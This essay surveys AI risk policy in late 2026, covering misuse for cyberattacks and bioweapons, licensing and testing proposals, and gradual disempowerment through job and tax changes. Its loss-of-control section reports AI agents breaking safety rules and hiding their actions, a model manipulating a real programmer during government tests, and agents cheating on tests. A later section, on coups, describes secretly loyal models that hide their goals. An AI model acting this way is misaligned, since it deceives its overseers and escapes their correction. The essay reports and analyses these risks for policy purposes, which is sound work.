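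The 2025 essay also recommends early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, transparency rules for developers, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government. It favours several regulators, ideally competing with one another, over a single one.

On this view, a licensing authority for AI models and a ban on open weights would both be premature. Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for measures that restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden companies for what others do with their tools, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. They are more open to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Their argument therefore gives no reason to oppose the EU's ban on AI tools that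 digitally undress people.

### When one user is enough

Slow adoption by organisations gives no protection against a person who can misuse AI alone. A hospital may take ten years to rebuild its routines around AI, but a criminal who wants to shut that hospital down may need only one capable model. Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor here because he thinks cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government action. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing both that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that human control can contain the risk without alignment.

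Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these programs because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. In biology, a model can supply information, but an attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment and learn skills that nobody writes down. Governments have a chance to intervene at each of these steps.

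This reply works best for well-run software companies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Their own theory implies that a hospital will be slow to fix its systems, because it has to find money and staff and change its routines. If open models trail the best by only a few months, thousands of such organisations have only those months to prepare. Delay is even more dangerous with biological risks, because a software update can't reverse an outbreak.

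Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions gain a few months at most, so governments have to build the defences anyway. That is a good argument for building them, but a government could still delay a dangerous release and use the time to help hospitals prepare. They accept that limiting access might help in the short run.

The larger doubt is whether governments will build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on it "underwhelming" and blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. They warn that governments that neglect this ordinary work may be forced into the more burdensome and less effective restrictions that resilience was supposed to make unnecessary.

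## The view that severe misuse and loss of control are close

Resilience takes years to build, and some people expect AI to become dangerous sooner than that. They think someone could soon use AI to knock out essential services or start an epidemic, or that people could lose control of an AI system. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, sets out this view. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton pioneered the methods behind modern AI, and their 23 co-authors included leading Chinese computer scientists. The group took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. They wrote that societies took decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

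On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

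### Cyberattack

A cyberattack on a large organisation involves getting into the network, looking for weaknesses in other machines, taking over accounts with more authority and eventually reaching the systems the organisation depends on. Each step takes skill and patience, so even a strong criminal group can attack only a limited number of targets at once. An AI system that completed every step alone would remove this limit, because one person could run hundreds of copies. In the worst case, hospitals, power suppliers and payment systems would fail together, with too few specialists to restore them all.

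AISI measures how much of a cyberattack a model can complete. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

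These networks had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

Shorter tasks give a better idea of how fast models are improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one.

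AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. It predicted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A successful run by the newest model typically cost $168.

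Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but still no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and used no cloud services, and a set-up error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. In eight months, however, models had progressed from a weakly defended network with planted flaws to a hardened one without them. The main obstacles still untested are getting in from outside and evading human defenders.

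Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In late November a cyberattack forced services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the government is treating the attack as AI-enabled, though investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the rise may come from organisations suspecting AI more readily.

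### Biological weapons

A person who wants to cause an epidemic needs knowledge, materials, the practical skill to make a dangerous agent and a way to release it. An AI model can supply knowledge and suggest why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. If this help is good enough, more people could attempt an attack, and skilled groups could attempt something worse. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

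Leading models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure whether the models help untrained people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of that question. The researchers preregistered their plan and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

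Those percentages represent about four people and five people, so the difference means very little. Using success on individual tasks, which gives more data, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

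Models have changed a good deal since then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that, according to Anthropic, older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company says this is no longer true of its newer models. Without a repeat of the trial on 2026 models, nobody can say how much the improvement helps novices.

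Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) shows that OpenAI's tests now go well beyond factual knowledge. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it develops new methods for computational biology. An outside company, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. These tests are closer to real research than exam questions are, but they run on a computer and leave out the practical difficulties that stopped most of the novices.

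A system card also describes a model's safeguards only at launch, which isn't enough because the model's behaviour can change later. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio regularly puts 542 biology prompts to a range of models, and in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. That change may have been welcome, but a similar change in how a model handles dangerous prompts could go unnoticed.

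Anthropic has also looked for misuse among its customers, and over 30 days it identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not tell whether the people involved intended harm or were doing legitimate science. The people in its detailed case studies were working scientists, so a trial with novices provides little evidence about what AI could do for such scientists.

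### Loss of control

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three had occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

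A system can develop a misaligned goal without anyone intending it. Developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and the measure rarely captures everything they want. An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by any means, including cheating. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well during training may behave differently in a new one.

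Such a goal is a nuisance in a weak system but dangerous in one that is good at hacking, persuasion and planning, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more access and no interruptions. Bengio and colleagues describe how a future system might gain people's trust, acquire funds and copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do. Switching off one copy would leave the others running.

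Internet access, broad permissions and poor monitoring create the conditions for losing control of an AI system, and people may create those conditions knowingly. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies, governments and armed forces to let AI make more decisions and to cut back on human checks, since rivals that skip the checks will be faster and cheaper. AI systems would then have influence that people had given them, without needing to seize it.

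On this account, removing any one of the conditions should prevent loss of control. The environment is the easiest to change, and the panel's immediate lesson from the breach was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned about training, because it found that agents trained by current methods may develop their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they are doing. A barrier that holds today may fail once agents can understand it and plan around it. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

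AISI has seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated hacking challenges. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. AISI described the behaviour as possible, sustained and new. As recently as December 2025, none of the models AISI had tested had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The July models had instructions to hack, so the rate of 10 in 122 can't be applied to ordinary use.

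Anthropic is less alarmed about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers it very unlikely that they have severe and pervasive misalignment the company has missed. It acknowledges, however, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. These reservations are serious because the report's conclusion relies partly on tests. AISI's letter to Burnham stated that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

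Researchers have observed the early steps towards loss of control, including AI systems taking forbidden actions and trying to hide them, but they have not observed a system that people were permanently unable to stop.

### What has become of the 2024 proposals

Bengio and colleagues released a first version of their paper in 2023, when the institutions they wanted barely existed. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared part of their diagnosis. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said governments should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", but the UK would not rush to regulate. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing models before release.

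The paper proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then support the same law. Companies have adopted a private version of this idea. OpenAI, for example, defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability in advance. Mathrubhumi reports that after GPT-6 Astra reached that level, the company delayed public access to the model and strengthened containment. But companies can change their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic's current policy is a plan the company can change at any time and so depends on trust.

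Binding law has advanced furthest in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one. Some American states also have laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

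| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Many developers do so, but they can rewrite the commitments |
| Developers report incidents | Law in the EU and some American states |
| Governments test models before release | Voluntary in the UK and the United States |
| Developers must show that a system is safe enough | Some publish risk reports, mostly by choice |
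| Developers protect models against state-level hackers | A general security duty in the EU; mostly company policy elsewhere |
| Governments license the most capable systems | Not adopted in the UK, the United States or the EU |

### Testing with the power to block a release

People who hold this view want a public body to test each frontier model and block its release if it is too dangerous. The United States and the UK currently provide only for testing, and only if the developer agrees. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In the UK, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls for independent checks and quick incident reports, but Burnham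 has so far asked companies to cooperate without compelling them.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release or after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

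If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so its power to block would depend on having good tests ready. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took AISI less than two days, but building the network took five months.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

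Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues wanted. They argued that evaluations can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting. They would therefore require developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within limits set by the government. Aviation and medical-device companies already do this. Under such a rule, a developer would have to resolve ambiguous test results before selling a model, whereas Anthropic's draft would allow the sale to go ahead.

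### Licensing, security and reporting

Testing at release comes too late for some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents still under evaluation. Governments could require developers to get a licence before building the most capable systems, and a regulator could attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license development, to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, and to give outside auditors full access from the start. A narrower American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*.

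Tests and licences achieve much less if someone can steal the model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and would have something close to what AISI tested on Zero Energy. Bengio and colleagues therefore called for security that can withstand state-level hackers. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. But thezvi notes that the company has not committed to meeting this standard if others don't.

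Securing frontier models delays misuse only for a limited time, because open-weight models catch up. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI's evidence, open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Help Net Security also reports that the NCSC expects models with Astra's cyber abilities to be openly available during 2027.

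Mandatory reporting would reveal failures that tests miss. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological safeguards had not covered exchanges with its contractors for 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No evaluation of the model itself would have found this gap, because the fault lay in how the company ran the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. It was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds it covers.

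### Do laboratory tests overstate the danger?

Sceptics can point out that a simulated network is a poor copy of a real one. Real companies have staff who investigate alarms, and attackers first have to get in. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* itself cautions that synthetic tests give a limited understanding of real-world use. The biology trial supports the sceptics even more strongly, since models that beat experts on paper made no clear difference to novices in a laboratory.

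Some tests use real systems. The security company Irregular gave models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. AISI also had several models attack a copy of its own systems with the same defences as the live version, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

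Tests can understate danger as well. When AISI measures task length, it limits how much text a model can process, yet Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The institute expects that a higher limit or better supporting software would improve results further. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy, a simulated network, may be more secure than many live business networks. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

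The objection is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, though it still holds for attacks on those with a capable security team. It is stronger for biological weapons, where the only large trial found no clear effect, though that trial used models that are now out of date. A government that waits for a better trial runs the risk that it will show greater danger.

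### Would licensing entrench large firms?

A large developer can pay for lawyers, auditors and months of tests more easily than a new company can. A sufficiently expensive licence protects the firms that already have one, and they may lobby for rules that their rivals can't afford. Critics have some reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's bill, because Anthropic is a leading developer and the bill would override some state laws and bar every federal agency except the Department of Commerce from seeking to suspend a model.

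The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. Bengio and colleagues wanted rules to focus on the few most powerful systems and spare academic research and small, predictable models. Anthropic's rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million. For companies that are not exempt, training a leading model is already so expensive that the price of a licence would seldom keep a newcomer out.

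Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Thresholds based on computing power avoid this at first but go out of date. A 2025 Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require federal testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bengio and colleagues estimated that training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match the capability of a model at the threshold with about a sixteenth of the computing power (2.5³ ≈ 16). Under the bill, only a joint resolution of Congress could change the definition.

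A rule based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely. The regulator would need a cheap first test for smaller developers, with a full review only for models that show a dangerous capability. That would keep costs low for most newcomers, but not for companies that release open weights. Since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, a cautious regulator might refuse to license its release. The large firms that sell access to closed models would then lose some of their cheapest competitors.

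## The view that slow changes to work and power are the most neglected risk

Licences, safety tests and incident reports all depend on someone finding a dangerous model or a harmful event. Some researchers think the greatest danger of the next two or three decades may involve neither. They expect companies and governments to gradually hand work and decisions to AI, usually because it is cheaper or better, until people have little influence over the economy or the state. No single step would be serious enough to justify an emergency response, and many would look like progress.

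### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this process its name. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't work without people. A company has to pay its workers, and its customers have money to spend mainly because they work too. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a population that obeys most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

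Governments that needed an educated workforce and a motivated army had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces that will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing the money with them. If AI systems did most of the work, and the companies that owned them paid most of the tax, any government could end up in a similar position.

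Competition would drive the change, since firms and armed forces that insist on human checks fall behind rivals that don't. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few such obligations for AI systems. Expectations add to the pressure. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most translation has little reason to train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to use AI.

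Kulveit and colleagues also explain why taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income might backfire. People would escape poverty, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In a mild outcome, people would be richer than today but have less and less say in decisions. In a severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs.

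This is an argument about mechanisms, and nobody has measured the process under way. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters because people keep their bargaining power as long as AI remains a poor substitute for them in a large share of jobs. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, unlike in Kulveit's, accumulated damage weakens society until some event triggers a collapse.

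### Could a small group seize power?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone plotting it. A coup, by contrast, has always required many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what an ambitious leader could do once soldiers and officials were no longer necessary.

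A head of state could replace human soldiers with AI systems that obey one person. Forethought imagines armed forces buying robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority.

If AI systems had taken over most of an AI company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which would be harder to detect. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army would buy one of them. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

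A few insiders might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design. They might not need to control a whole army, since coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

Each of these routes requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, including systems that surpass the best human strategists and weapons designers. Forethought notes that experts disagree about whether and when AI will become this capable, though many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. AI's hacking ability, which is also on Forethought's list, has advanced quickly since the report was published.

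An AI-enabled coup would be sudden, but it would depend on gradual automation, because the plotter would need armed forces and ministries that already run on AI. A government that licensed only two or three frontier developers, or merged them into one national project, could supervise dangerous models more easily, but fewer people would have to agree before someone misused those models. Forethought therefore advises against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

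### Dependence on a few suppliers

Only a few organisations build frontier AI now. Forethought expects rising development costs to reduce the number further, and thinks a company whose AI could do its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals. The Financial Stability Board worried that a failure at one of the few suppliers behind generative AI could spread to many banks. People who worry about power are also concerned that a bank or ministry that can't operate without a supplier is in a poor position to refuse that supplier's terms.

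Control of computing power could matter even more. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a company can copy an AI worker as many times as its hardware allows. In an economy that relied on such workers, the number of chips someone controlled would determine how much work they could command. Open-weight models weaken the leading developers' hold because they trail the best models by only a few months, but running them on a large scale still requires the chips.

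### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence that AI is already changing who gets work comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far a large language model could take over their tasks.

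In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, not where they use it as an aid.

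Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI is not destroying work in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

The Bank of Korea found a similar pattern. South Koreans aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier, according to IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026), and highly exposed sectors accounted for 268,000 of the loss. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, most of them in the same sectors. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that young people's share of new hires dropped from 36.9% in 2014–2019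 to 29.3% in 2024–2026, while most other employment indicators changed little. South Korea also has fewer young people every year, which would reduce youth employment even without AI. The country's National Assembly Budget Office was more cautious than the central bank. It judged the harm from AI to be limited so far, though it found declines among young people in fields such as accounting and writing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is Generative AI Taking Away Professional Jobs from Young People?*

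Remote work is the main rival explanation. A beginner needs supervision and learns by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this idea with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). High exposure to either AI or remote work, taken alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

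Research on unemployment also suggests that AI is not the main reason young people are struggling to find work. American graduates aged 22 to 27 had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in March 2026, against 4.2% for the whole workforce. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers estimate remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *Class of 2026*, by the American think tank EPI, adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of AI adoption in Denmark also found that it was not the main cause of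 the decline in early-career employment.

Remote work probably explains much of the decline up to 2025. It explains less well why the American gap kept widening in 2026, or why the declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they control for remote work. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their study covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring. Young people's difficulty in finding a first job is therefore much better established than AI's role in it. Neither body of evidence shows that employers need people less overall, which gradual disempowerment would require.

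### Learning with AI and learning on the job

A shortage of first jobs can cause harm long after the young people affected have found other work. Lambert and Schindler describe early-career jobs as the main way people learn skills, and warn that a lasting decline would leave fewer experienced workers later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers have been safer because much of what they know comes from practice, which AI reproduces less well than textbook knowledge. They got that practice as juniors. If employers stop training beginners in the 2020s, they could run short of people who can check an AI system's work in the 2040s.

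Something similar could happen earlier, at school. In the mathematics experiment described at the start, students who had practised with an AI tutor did worse in examinations than students who had never used AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will make worthless, but these students lost ground without making that choice. The experiment can't show whether such losses last into working life. If they do, people would come to depend on AI without ever having judged it better than themselves.

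### What happens to tax revenue

Many governments tax income from work more heavily than income from capital, such as profits, so they lose revenue when income shifts from work to capital. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60% of national income. Its revenue is 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 15% = 24% of national income. If labour's share falls to 50%, revenue falls to 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 15% = 22.5%. The government loses a sixteenth of its revenue without changing its tax rates, perhaps just as more people need support.

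AI could make up the difference by making the economy about 7% larger, or the government could raise the tax on capital. The table shows the tax rate needed and also covers a much more extreme case, in which workers receive only 20% of national income.

| Labour's share of income | Revenue at the original rates | Capital tax rate needed to keep revenue at 24% | Share of that revenue paid by workers |
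|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 15% | 75% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 18% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 22.5% | 25% |

Even in the extreme case, the capital tax rate stays below the 30% that workers already pay. The tax may still be hard to collect, because owners can move capital abroad more easily than most workers can move. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the last column, which shows that even a reform that rescued the budget would leave the government depending on workers for only a quarter of its revenue, down from three-quarters.

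### The missing institutions

Governments would first need to detect the change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used private payroll data because the main American surveys either lack the necessary detail or are too small to track young workers in exposed jobs. A university and a payroll company now publish a monthly tracker of the gap, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), but it covers only the company's clients, and neither partner has a public duty to continue it. A statistical office could require employers to report which tasks they give to AI, then link the answers to employment records. That would also help to settle the argument about remote work. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls detailed data on AI adoption in workplaces the priority. Kulveit and colleagues also want broader measures,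 such as AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Income support has the same gap as the statistics. Unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, but in the American data, employers are failing to hire young people, who may never have had one. A scheme for this kind of automation would have to cover people looking for their first job and draw on taxes that don't shrink when total wages do. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. Subsidised work would preserve some of the dependence on people that a cash payment removes, although an employer who keeps workers only for the subsidy doesn't really need them.

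Competition authorities can already block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position. But a bank can come to depend on a single AI supplier through a series of ordinary purchases, without a merger or any abuse. To prevent that, an authority would need the power to make suppliers let customers switch, and to act before a dominant company had done anything wrong. Governments could start with their own purchases. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised developer can't control the whole arsenal.

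Forethought also proposes limits on the state. It says government AI should follow the law and serve no party's interests, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, with access to their training data and internal workings. A leader who wanted to seize power could try to abolish these rules. Forethought answers that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if they saw a clear opportunity.

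Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI. They would require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, but they see these measures mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

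### Have societies adapted to this before?

Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and most people still have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human abilities are general. Cash machines, for example, did not put every bank teller out of work, since tellers could move to other tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American employment records that begin in the late 1970s and distinguishes jobs in established firms from jobs created by new ones. It argues that job losses show up before job creation, which makes the early years of a technological change look worse than the later ones. If so, the shortage of first jobs may be an ordinary stage of adjustment.

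80,000 Hours replies by imagining a cash machine that also runs the bank's computers, helps set its strategy and advises its customers, all more cheaply than people could. A displaced teller would have no other job to move to within the bank, and a similar system could do the new jobs elsewhere. The reply assumes AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. Such AI would break the historical pattern, but experienced workers in exposed occupations have so far kept their jobs, which suggests that it has not yet arrived in most workplaces.

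A different reply follows from *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it holds even if new jobs appear. Societies adapted to earlier machines partly through public schooling, wider voting rights and strikes, which were possible because employers and governments needed ordinary people. If AI weakens that need, people will have to adapt with less bargaining power than earlier generations had. It would be better to secure the necessary institutions while people are still hard to replace. The history of oil states gives some support to this advice. Norway was a democracy with strong public institutions before it found oil and has remained one, whereas many countries that were autocracies when they became rich from oil have stayed autocratic.

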